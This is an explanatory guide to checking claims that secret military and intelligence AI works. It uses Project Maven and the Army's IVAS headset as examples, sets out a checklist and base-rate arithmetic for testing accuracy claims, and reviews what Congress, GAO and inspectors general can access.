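# How to Verify Claims That Secret Military and Intelligence AI Works

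## Secret military and intelligence AI, and who checks whether it works

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for targets in drone video and satellite images, to look for threats in phone data and social media, and increasingly to run cyber operations. The officials in charge of these systems and the companies that sell them say the systems find targets faster, catch what people miss, or let a small staff do the work of a large one. These are effectiveness claims, meaning claims that a system achieves a result that matters to its users, not just that it runs as designed.

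People who hear claims that secret military and intelligence AI works can seldom see the evidence. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI are untested, and that the Pentagon often withholds from Congress and the public even basic information about how well its systems perform. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy.

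### Why the evidence is secret

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic American rules on official secrets. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, administers it. Officials may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and they can describe the damage. The level of classification (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) depends on how severe the expected damage is. Eligible subjects include weapons systems, intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", which could cover almost any test result for a military AI system. To read classified material, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know".

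There is a clear reason to hide test results, because an enemy who knows a system's error rates can exploit them. If a detector tends to miss trucks in snow, the enemy will move its trucks when it snows. If analysts stop looking after too many false alarms, the enemy will use cheap decoys to cause them. But hiding error rates also makes the system harder to check, because they are the first numbers a checker would ask for.

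The same order forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency, error or embarrassment, but it is unclear how well officials follow that rule. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) argues that agencies classify far too much, under presidents of both parties, and so leave lawmakers and the public without the information they need to tell whether government actions are lawful or effective.

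The Pentagon places its most sensitive work in special access programs, classified programs that only named people may enter, in addition to the ordinary clearance rules. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows these programs where the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary protection falls short, or where a statute requires them. Restricting access reduces the chance of leaks, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake. The government acknowledges some of these programs, while the existence of others is classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, only eight senior members of the congressional defense committees may learn of the most sensitive ones, called "waived" programs.

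Private companies build much of the software and keep parts of it as trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner keeps confidential, such as source code, training data or the results of in-house tests. Without this protection, rivals could copy what a company paid to develop, and fewer firms would sell to the government. But the protection also limits what the public can learn, because the Freedom of Information Act, the public's main tool for getting government records, has broad exemptions for trade secrets and commercial information. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) suggests keeping systems closed to the market while allowing trusted government partners to audit them under strict contract terms.

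### The double and the triple black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, calls this situation the "double black box". The first box is the secrecy around national security decisions, and the second is the AI model itself. A modern model computes its output from a very large number of learned numerical weights, and neither its users nor its programmers can generally say why it made one recommendation rather than another. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article that previewed her 2025 book, Deeks argues that each box makes the other worse. Outsiders already struggle to learn what the government decided, and now the officials who decided may be unable to fully explain it.

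A security clearance also doesn't make someone a competent judge of software. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Its staff interviewed officials at many levels who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts, according to *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from the book. Officials have had several years of practice since then, but Deeks still seems right to worry that if only a handful of insiders can assess a system's quality, they may talk one another into believing in it.

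Toh and Ayoub add a third box, proprietary ownership. When a vendor keeps control of key parts of a system, even the military may be unable to test or secure what it has bought. They cite a September 2025 Army memo about a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril and other contractors. The memo called the system a "black box" and warned that the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says it dealt with the problem immediately.

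Some of these boxes obstruct a check on effectiveness more than others. A clearance and a need to know can open the box of official secrecy, and a well-drafted contract can open the vendor's. Nobody can fully open the model, but a checker can score its answers against the truth without knowing how it reached them, much as a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands the mechanism. The checker does lose some confidence that a good score will hold up in conditions the test left out, which is a serious loss in war.

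### Maven, the recurring example

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users, starting with software to review drone footage. Cameras in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining and analysing data, took over and has remained the main contractor.

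"Maven" now refers to two things that are easy to confuse, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Maven, or Project Maven, is the whole program, including the computer-vision models that find and label objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built platform that US forces use to combine intelligence and to find and manage targets. It takes in the vision models' labels along with much other data. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

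In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a yellow box appears around a possible target in live video or a satellite image. When the user selects the target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons in the area, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Human analysts remain responsible for confirming the labels. In recent years the platform has gained a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which lets users ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

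That language model has been Anthropic's Claude. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on Claude's use, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge has since permanently blocked the label (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*). The dispute matters here because the Pentagon wants to be able to use models from several companies, and a finding about the platform with one model may not hold when it uses another.

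Two agencies long shared responsibility for the platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military and intelligence services, handled the vision models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licenses and managed the text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that office to take over the whole platform and told the department to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defense budget.

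By then the United States was at war with Iran, and its forces were using the platform to choose and strike targets. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Officials credit the platform with helping US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure counts strikes and doesn't show how often the targeting data had correctly identified the people and objects hit.

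Maven is a good case for studying verification because so much about it is public. Palantir publishes demonstrations, and generals and officials praise the system at conferences. Outsiders know who built it and roughly what it does, but they have far less evidence of how well it works.

### Three meanings of "it works"

When an official says that a system works, a listener may take this to mean that it runs to specification, that it achieves its purpose, or that it is lawful.

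A system can meet its specification and still not help its users. Suppose a contract calls for a detector that labels nine in ten vehicles in clear daytime video. The program office or the vendor can check whether it does so in a developmental test, which is run during development to see whether a system meets its specification. But a detector that passes may not help the unit that receives it, because the unit works mostly under cloud or because its analysts spend all the time they save on clearing false alarms. Finding this out requires an operational test, with ordinary users in realistic conditions, or good records from real use.

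The Army's augmented-reality headset shows how expensive it can be to decide late what a system is for. In 2021 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $22 billion to develop it for combat troops. Toh and Ayoub recount that the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that program officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in battle. At a hearing the next year, a congressman revealed that a majority of soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from it. By then the program had cost about $1.5 billion.

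Legality is also a separate question from effectiveness. A surveillance program could find every suspect on its list and still break the law because its operators lacked a required warrant, and a lawful program could find no one. Deeks discusses legality and competence under separate headings in her book. She also treated efficacy as a problem of its own in a March 2026 lecture, which Handrinos (2026) summarised in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. The two questions overlap, since a targeting system that often mistakes civilians for soldiers is a poor weapon and may also put its users in breach of the laws of war. But they require different evidence. A lawyer looks for the authority to act and the limits on it, while someone judging effectiveness needs ground truth (the best independent record of what was there or what happened) and a way to compare the system's outputs with it.

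Effectiveness is the subject from here on.

### Who checks

Congress's armed services and intelligence committees oversee secret military and intelligence AI programs, and Congress decides whether to keep funding them. But the committees depend heavily on what the executive branch tells them, and Deeks observes that they have had trouble understanding technically complex programs even when they get access. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) adds that legislators may not learn that AI played a part in an intelligence report or a weapons failure, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

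The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits government programs for Congress to see whether they deliver what the public pays for. In April 2025 it reported on the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. The Maven Smart System is now central to that plan. GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had yet to set concrete goals and track progress toward them, which can leave even an auditor with full access with nothing to measure results against.

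An inspector general audits and investigates an executive agency from within, and also reports to Congress. The headset audit is typical of this work.

Of all the official bodies, the Pentagon's testing office (the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) comes closest to having effectiveness as its whole job. It oversees operational tests of major weapons systems and reports the results to Congress. Toh and Ayoub report that it oversees 268 systems, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support. It chooses, in coordination with two other Pentagon offices, which special access programs to oversee.

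Outside researchers and reporters have no clearance and no right to the files. They work from contracts, budgets, interviews and leaks. Bloomberg published some of the few independent figures on Maven's accuracy. Deeks lists other possible checks, among them courts, government lawyers, whistleblowers, foreign allies and technology companies. Courts and lawyers deal mainly with legality. Patel doubts that the companies will restrain the government much, and quotes Deeks's warning that they might misrepresent how well their systems perform.

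All of these people now work under a policy that favors speed. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on national security AI that replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says one aim is for agencies to assure that the systems they field are robust and controllable. Because this leaves agencies vouching for their own systems, someone else has to check whether they are right.

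To verify a claim that a secret AI system works, a checker first restates it so that evidence could show it to be false. The checker then needs access to the government's records and the vendor's performance data to judge whether the tests were fair and the testers independent, and to compare the test results with what happened in real use. People without a clearance have to get as far as they can on other evidence. Anyone who reaches a finding must report it to readers who may never see the evidence for it. For the most powerful AI, new technical methods may let a developer prove a test result without revealing the model or the test, but those methods will still need an institution that outsiders trust.

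## Turning a claim of success into one that can be tested

In December 2024 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, boasted that Project Maven had "really changed the history of the world". A Lawfare review of a book about the program quoted him and called this corporate hyperbole. The claim also can't be checked, because no test result could show it to be false. Most official claims about military AI are more modest, but many are still hard to test. An official may say that a system is faster without saying faster than what, or that it finds targets without saying how anyone confirmed that they were targets.

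A checker should fill these gaps before looking at the evidence, because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find some measure on which the system did well.

### The checklist

For any claim, the checker writes down six things:

1. The task. "Finding targets" could mean drawing a box around a vehicle, recognising the vehicle as a missile launcher, or deciding that it is lawful and worthwhile to strike. A system may be good at the first of these and useless for the last.
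2. The comparison. The system might be better than older software, than analysts working by hand, or than a different unit in a different war. Usually the most informative comparison is with the same people doing the same job with their current tools.
3. The conditions. These include terrain, weather, the enemy's efforts to hide, the users' training and the version of the software. Versions now change quickly. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release.
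4. The measure. This is a number with a unit, such as the share of launchers found, or the minutes between the first image and an approved target.
5. The source of ground truth. In an exercise, the organisers know where they parked the vehicles. In a war, someone has to find out afterwards what was there, and the system's own labels can't serve as the answer key.
6. The result that would count as failure. The checker and the claim's supporters should agree on it before the test.

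No one needs a security clearance to ask these questions. The answers may be secret, but a member of Congress can ask an official whether anyone set a failing score without asking what the score was.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about the Maven Smart System is that it let the Army's 18th Airborne Corps match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A targeting cell is the staff who choose targets and assign weapons to them. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains. It took the claim from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

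Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The study is about how the Army and its suppliers built the platform, and Probasco writes that it does not focus on the details of the system or its use. Probasco makes the comparison with 2003 in two sentences, without defining "performance", giving a score for either cell or citing a document.

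The task of picking targets that will soon move and striking them is reasonably clear. But the comparison is between exercises and a war. The corps developed the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked against an enemy who moved, hid and shot back.

The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. Probasco counts roughly 20 people "in" the new cell, but writes that the old one "benefitted from" 2,000, a figure that could include staff who supported it from elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped develop the new platform, and their engineers are presumably not among the 20.

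The claim could still be broadly true. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that collects the data could let a cell do the same work with far fewer people. But that saving in labor would not show how often the cell picks the right target. A smaller cell also has fewer people who might catch a mistake.

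Army leaders hope to go further, with units that choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If a cell of 20 did this, and each decision took only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco describes these as "high-quality" decisions, but nobody could test that without a definition of quality.

### A thousand targets in a day

The claim that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran came from the military's own fact sheets and other releases, including a Central Command list of the weapons used from 1:15 a.m. on February 28 (Defense One, 2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the number at a March 2 briefing, summarised in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*.

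The first day's total is a count of things hit. Caine said that long-range weapons had struck "hundreds of preplanned targets". IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports him saying that the campaign followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. So the total depended heavily on how many aircraft and missiles the United States could send against a list it already had. Maven may have helped to build, update or rank that list, but the total doesn't show how much.

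Later accounts gave the software a larger role. The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of importance, according to The Decoder. CSIS wrote that US forces used Maven to "help strike" more than 1,000 targets. By August, Kane and Chaudhry were writing that Central Command had used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets that day. A figure for targets that forces struck had become a figure for targets that AI produced. A checker should therefore go back to the first source, or they may end up testing a claim that the military never made.

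The size of the improvement is also unclear. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. If Cooper meant the number of targets, American forces could already hit about 500 in a day without Maven, and the gain is nearly twofold. Both statements could be right if CSIS was measuring something else, such as the number of targets one staff can handle, but it doesn't give its baseline.

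Officials have also made claims about correctness. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the operation the "most-precise aerial operation in history" (transcript in Iran Watch, 2026). "Precise" might mean that bombs landed near their aim points, or that they hit few civilians. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because a bomb can land exactly where the crew aimed it, on a building that someone had misidentified. The White House later said that all of the campaign's 13,000 targets were legitimate. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) contrasts this claim with news reports of destroyed civilian buildings, including a girls' school in Minab.

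### Ten times faster, then five times faster again

CSIS also reports that computer vision made targeting ten times faster, and that large language models then made it another five times faster. Its source is an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The agency handled the vision models, so the official was in a good position to know, but was also assessing the agency's own work.

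Multiplied together, the tenfold and fivefold gains make targeting fifty times faster, but the fivefold gain is in volume. According to Manson, as reported by GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. Those figures don't show how long each target takes, since a staff can raise its daily total by working on more targets at once. If the earlier 1,000 a day resulted from the tenfold gain, the starting point was about 100 a day, but CSIS doesn't say which unit worked at that rate, or when.

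It is also unclear how much faster processing helps. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, the platform could have processed all of them in under three days. Unless people rejected most of what it processed, something else, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions, probably limited the pace of strikes for most of the campaign. In that case, even faster processing would have added little.

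These figures also don't show whether the extra speed caused more mistakes. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigor, but gives no data. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. That worry seems plausible given the 72-second figure, but it isn't a measurement either. To find out who is right, someone would have to compare the error rates at the old and new pace.

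### The accuracy figures from 2024

Bloomberg published some accuracy figures in 2024. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and in snow its accuracy fell to 30 percent or less.

These numbers are too old to cite as Maven's current accuracy. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which developers revised the software and soldiers tried it again. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. CSIS writes that by all accounts the platform's performance has improved dramatically since Probasco's study. That is easy to believe, given how much AI has improved in general, but CSIS offers no new accuracy figure. The newer public numbers are for users, data feeds and targets.

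The old figures are still a better model for a claim than the newer ones, because they specify a task (identifying tanks), a human comparison and a condition that made performance worse. But "correctly identified 60 percent" is ambiguous. It could mean that Maven recognised 60 of every 100 real tanks, or that 60 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks were tanks. The figures also compare Maven with soldiers, when it would be more useful to compare soldiers who have Maven with soldiers who don't. A machine can do worse than a soldier on each image and still be useful if it searches thousands of images that no soldier would have had time to open.

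### Sensitivity, false alarms and precision

Three measures remove the first ambiguity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real cases among all the cases examined.

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles.

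| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All vehicles | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are right, so the precision is about 8 percent. This surprises most people the first time they see it. A 1 percent error rate sounds small, but there are 999 harmless vehicles for every launcher, and 1 percent of a very large number is still a lot of vehicles. As a formula:

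precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

An official could truthfully say that this detector finds 90 percent of launchers, or that it sorts 99 percent of all vehicles correctly. The second statement is almost worthless, because a detector that never raised an alarm would sort 99.9 percent of the vehicles correctly and find no launchers.

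The formula also shows which improvements matter most. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would increase the precision to only about 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent instead would increase it to about 47 percent. When the target is rare, precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on sensitivity, yet officials seldom mention the false-alarm rate.

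A precision figure can mislead people when targets are more common in the test than in the field. The same detector, tested on 500 launchers and 500 ordinary vehicles, would raise 450 true alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 99 percent. A vendor could report this number honestly, and a unit in the field, where launchers are much rarer, would still find that eleven in every twelve alarms were false. Anyone given a precision figure should therefore ask how common the targets were in the test and how common they will be in use.

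Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on what people do with the alarms. If analysts check each one, the software has reduced their work from 100,000 vehicles to 1,089 but missed ten launchers. That could be an excellent tradeoff. If a unit fired on every alarm, it would hit eleven harmless vehicles for each launcher.

Officials often respond to worries about false alarms by saying that a person reviews every target. The same arithmetic applies to that person's decisions. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 percent of the real launchers the software flags and 5 percent of the false alarms. The approved list then contains 81 launchers and about 50 harmless vehicles, so more than a third of it is wrong. A real reviewer might approve more than 5 percent of the false alarms, because the vehicles that fooled the software are likely to be the ones that look most like launchers.

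This is also why the number of targets a system produces doesn't show how many are correct. If an engineer lowers the confidence threshold at which a detector flags a vehicle, the system produces more targets per day, but most of the additional ones are false.

A checker could now rewrite the claim that Maven helps a small cell find targets as, for example: in winter, in wooded country, 20 trained soldiers using this month's version of Maven will find at least 80 of 100 hidden launchers within 24 hours, while nominating no more than 20 harmless vehicles as targets. A second cell of 20 searches the same area for the same time with the tools it used before Maven. The organisers check both cells' results against their record of where they put the vehicles. The claim fails if the Maven cell finds fewer than 80 launchers, nominates more than 20 harmless vehicles, or finds no more launchers than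 the other cell. These numbers are illustrative. Commanders should set the real ones, since they know how much harm a missed launcher or a wrong strike would do, and test designers can work out how many vehicles and repetitions they need.

### The headset that had no passing score

The Army did not define a failing result, the last item on the list, when it developed its augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). Program officials made user acceptance a core metric and surveyed soldiers after each major trial, but they never decided how much acceptance was enough, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). The surveys showed both positive and negative reactions, and without a passing score nobody could say whether the headset had passed. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88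 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. The public version of the audit omits the survey results.

The Army objected that the $21.88 billion was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign buyers. It also argued that user acceptance is hard to measure objectively, because soldiers' opinions vary with fatigue, weather and habit, and that soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. This argument has some merit, and a program that gave its first users a veto would sometimes reject a good idea. But the auditors wanted each program to choose its own threshold and write it down, not to give users a veto or apply one standard across the Army. When they published the audit, all three of their recommendations were still unresolved.

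The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had also reported that the program lacked an adequate strategy for measuring whether the headset's known faults were getting better.

Two months after the audit, the Army ran the kind of comparison the checklist calls for. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its current equipment, and soldiers shot on three live-fire ranges with both, by day and by night. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the company did better on its missions with the current equipment. On the range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and took longer to engage them. User acceptance "remains low", the office wrote. These results also weaken the Army's argument about subjective opinions, because target hits and engagement times are objective measures.

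The Army went on to order an improved version of the headset, 1.1, but never gave it an operational test, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. It planned an operational assessment of the next version, 1.2, for April 2025, then canceled it and decided not to produce or field any version, as DOT&E later reported. Almost 10,000 finished headsets are obsolete and in storage. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the program's cost at an estimated $1.8 billion and finds that it has delivered no operational capability. A successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is starting with new prototypes.

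Army officials told Task & Purpose that the IVAS headset's reliability was "not acceptable", and that version 1.2 was more reliable but cost too much to produce at scale (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*). The Army had finished buying the first 10,000 headsets before it decided not to field them.

The Army kept buying the headset after the 2022 trial, even though the results were clear enough without a threshold. A threshold would have helped only if the Army had also agreed to stop buying the headset if it failed. A checker should therefore ask what will happen to the contract if the system misses its threshold, and get the answer in writing before the test.

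## What Congress, auditors and inspectors general may see

Once a checker has written down a claim and the result that would refute it, someone has to get the records. For a classified program, the main outside bodies that can demand them are congressional committees, GAO and the inspectors general. All have broad formal rights to records, but the exceptions mostly concern intelligence and sensitive operations, where the military uses much of its AI.

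### Congress

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their office entitles them to see classified information. In practice, their access depends on their committees. The armed services committees authorise military programs, the appropriations committees fund them, and the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, which must by law keep those committees informed of their activities.

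A single AI system can fall under several of these committees. Until 2026 an intelligence agency and the Pentagon's chief AI office shared responsibility for Maven. A member of Congress who wanted to know how often a wrong label had led to a wrong strike might have had to ask two sets of officials, through two committees.

Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the defense secretary to report on special access programs to the defense committees by March 1 each year. Each program's entry must include a brief description, the major milestones and the costs, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 119*. The Pentagon could supply all of this without telling the committees how often a system is wrong, so a member who wants an error rate has to ask for it. The best time to ask may be before the program begins. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal law, explains that the Pentagon can't start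 a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the committees. Members can use that time to ask what result would count as failure.

The secretary can leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. The law, as published on Justia, then requires the secretary to give that information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chairman and the senior minority-party member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists says eight members may learn of these "waived" programs. But the number could be as high as twelve because, according to PolicyRisk, the law's definition of the defense committees also includes their defense subcommittees. This group is different from the Gang of Eight, the party leaders in both houses and the heads of the intelligence committees, to whom the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert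 actions.

Small briefings protect secrets but are a poor way to check a number. If an official tells a committee chairman that a detector is 95 percent accurate, someone needs to ask how common the targets were in the test and how many false alarms there were. A technical aide is most likely to think of these questions but may not be allowed in the room. Unlike members, aides need clearances, and for a special access program they also need the Pentagon's permission. Since 2021 each senator has been able to get one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence. Most of the work therefore falls to a few committee staff, who cover many other programs and may know little about machine learning.

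Congress's strongest power over these programs is its control of funding. It can refuse to fund a program or "fence" part of the budget, holding it back until the agency delivers a report or a test result. After the Army's headset did badly in its 2022 trial, Congress turned down a request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 more and provided $40 million to develop a better version, Bloomberg reported. The Army went on with the headsets it had already ordered, but Congress had kept the loss from growing much larger. Maven's new status as a program of record should make it easier for the committees to identify a sum to withhold. They would probably be reluctant to withhold money from a system that troops depend on in a war, so they would do better to set conditions before the system becomes indispensable.

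### GAO

Congress can also ask its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate. Section 716 of Title 31 requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities and spending. If an agency refuses, the head of GAO can formally demand the information in writing and eventually sue. But GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, although Congress has since passed a law to reinforce GAO's right to sue.

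GAO and the intelligence agencies have argued for decades about how far GAO's general right to records applies to the agencies. In 1988 the Justice Department argued that Congress had given this oversight to the intelligence committees alone, and GAO disagreed. Congress later told the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for GAO's access, and the Director issued *Intelligence Community Directive 114* in 2011. Under the directive, agencies must cooperate with GAO and may not turn it away merely because a program is funded through the intelligence budget. However, they generally may not give GAO information for an audit of "core" intelligence work, which includes collection, analysis, analytical techniques, counterintelligence and funding. The head of GAO warned at the time that agencies might interpret some of the directive's terms too broadly.

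Even a fairly ordinary reading would keep GAO from reviewing much of an agency's AI. Software that picks suspicious calls out of phone data is an analytical technique, and so, arguably, is a model that labels vehicles in satellite images. An auditor could probably find out what the agency paid for the software and whether it had trained the users, but might not be able to learn how many of the flagged calls were worth investigating.

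In practice GAO gets some cooperation. It surveyed ten Pentagon components for an October 2026 report, and the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency were among those that replied. But the survey was mainly about guidance and oversight, and they might not have answered a request for the vision models' error rates. GAO may have a better claim to Maven's records now that the chief AI office runs the platform, because that office is not an intelligence agency. Access will depend largely on where the models' test records are kept.

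GAO also can't make anyone act on what it finds. It recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. GAO lists the recommendation as open and says that, as of September 2025, the Pentagon had sent nothing new since its August 2024 plan.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general have a right to their own agency's records and can subpoena documents from companies. The Pentagon's inspector general can also subpoena testimony from people outside the federal government, a power many other inspectors general lack. It could in principle make a vendor's engineer explain under oath how the company tested a model.

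The defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from carrying out any audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary can do this even after the inspector general has begun work, according to an older version of the law (OpenJurist, *5 USC Appendix 8*). An audit of whether Maven picks the right targets would almost certainly need information about operations or intelligence, so the secretary could block it. The heads of some other departments have similar powers, including the Treasury secretary (the text is on GovInfo).

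If the secretary uses the power to block an audit, the inspector general must report it, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*, and the report goes to Congress. Blocking an audit of a troubled program would therefore draw the committees' attention to the program, so secretaries probably use the power rarely. The bigger danger may be that an inspector general decides not to propose an audit the secretary would dislike, because Congress would then receive no report.

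### The removals of January 2025

President Trump fired 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. They received identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump administration*. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Congress added these requirements in 2022 because Trump had fired two inspectors general in 2020.

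Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). She reasoned that the president could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. The White House had called the officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and its lawyers argued that the limits on removal were unconstitutional. Reyes postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member.

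The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). This weakens the inspectors general's case but may not defeat it, because the law they rely on only required the president to give notice and reasons for firing them. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes a later decision in which a district judge held that Congress can still protect some lower-ranking officials. But that judge relied on an 1886 precedent about officers appointed by department heads, so the decision may not help the Pentagon's inspector general, whom the president appoints. In July 2026 the two sides were preparing to ask Judge Reyes for a final judgment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's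 docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*.

Platte Moring became the Pentagon's inspector general in December 2025, after the Senate confirmed him (DoD Inspector General's *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General*). He had earlier been a deputy general counsel in the defense secretary's office (ExecutiveGov's *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General*). In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he described the inspector general's office as independent, with a mission that includes promoting the effectiveness of Pentagon programs (*Advance Policy Questions for Platte B. Moring III*). An audit of whether a targeting system works would fit that mission.

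It is hard to say how much the removals have affected the office's audits. *Pentagon Getting First Senate-Confirmed Watchdog in 7 Years* (2022) reported that the Pentagon had gone nearly seven years without a confirmed inspector general before Storch. In the decade before Moring arrived, it had one for only a little over two years. The office can produce unwelcome findings without a confirmed leader, since it published its critical audit of the Army's headset under an acting inspector general. But the person in charge now knows that the president may dismiss an inspector general without notice and that a court may not reverse the dismissal.

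### What they have examined

GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general have published a good deal about military AI, but most of it is about how the Pentagon manages AI.

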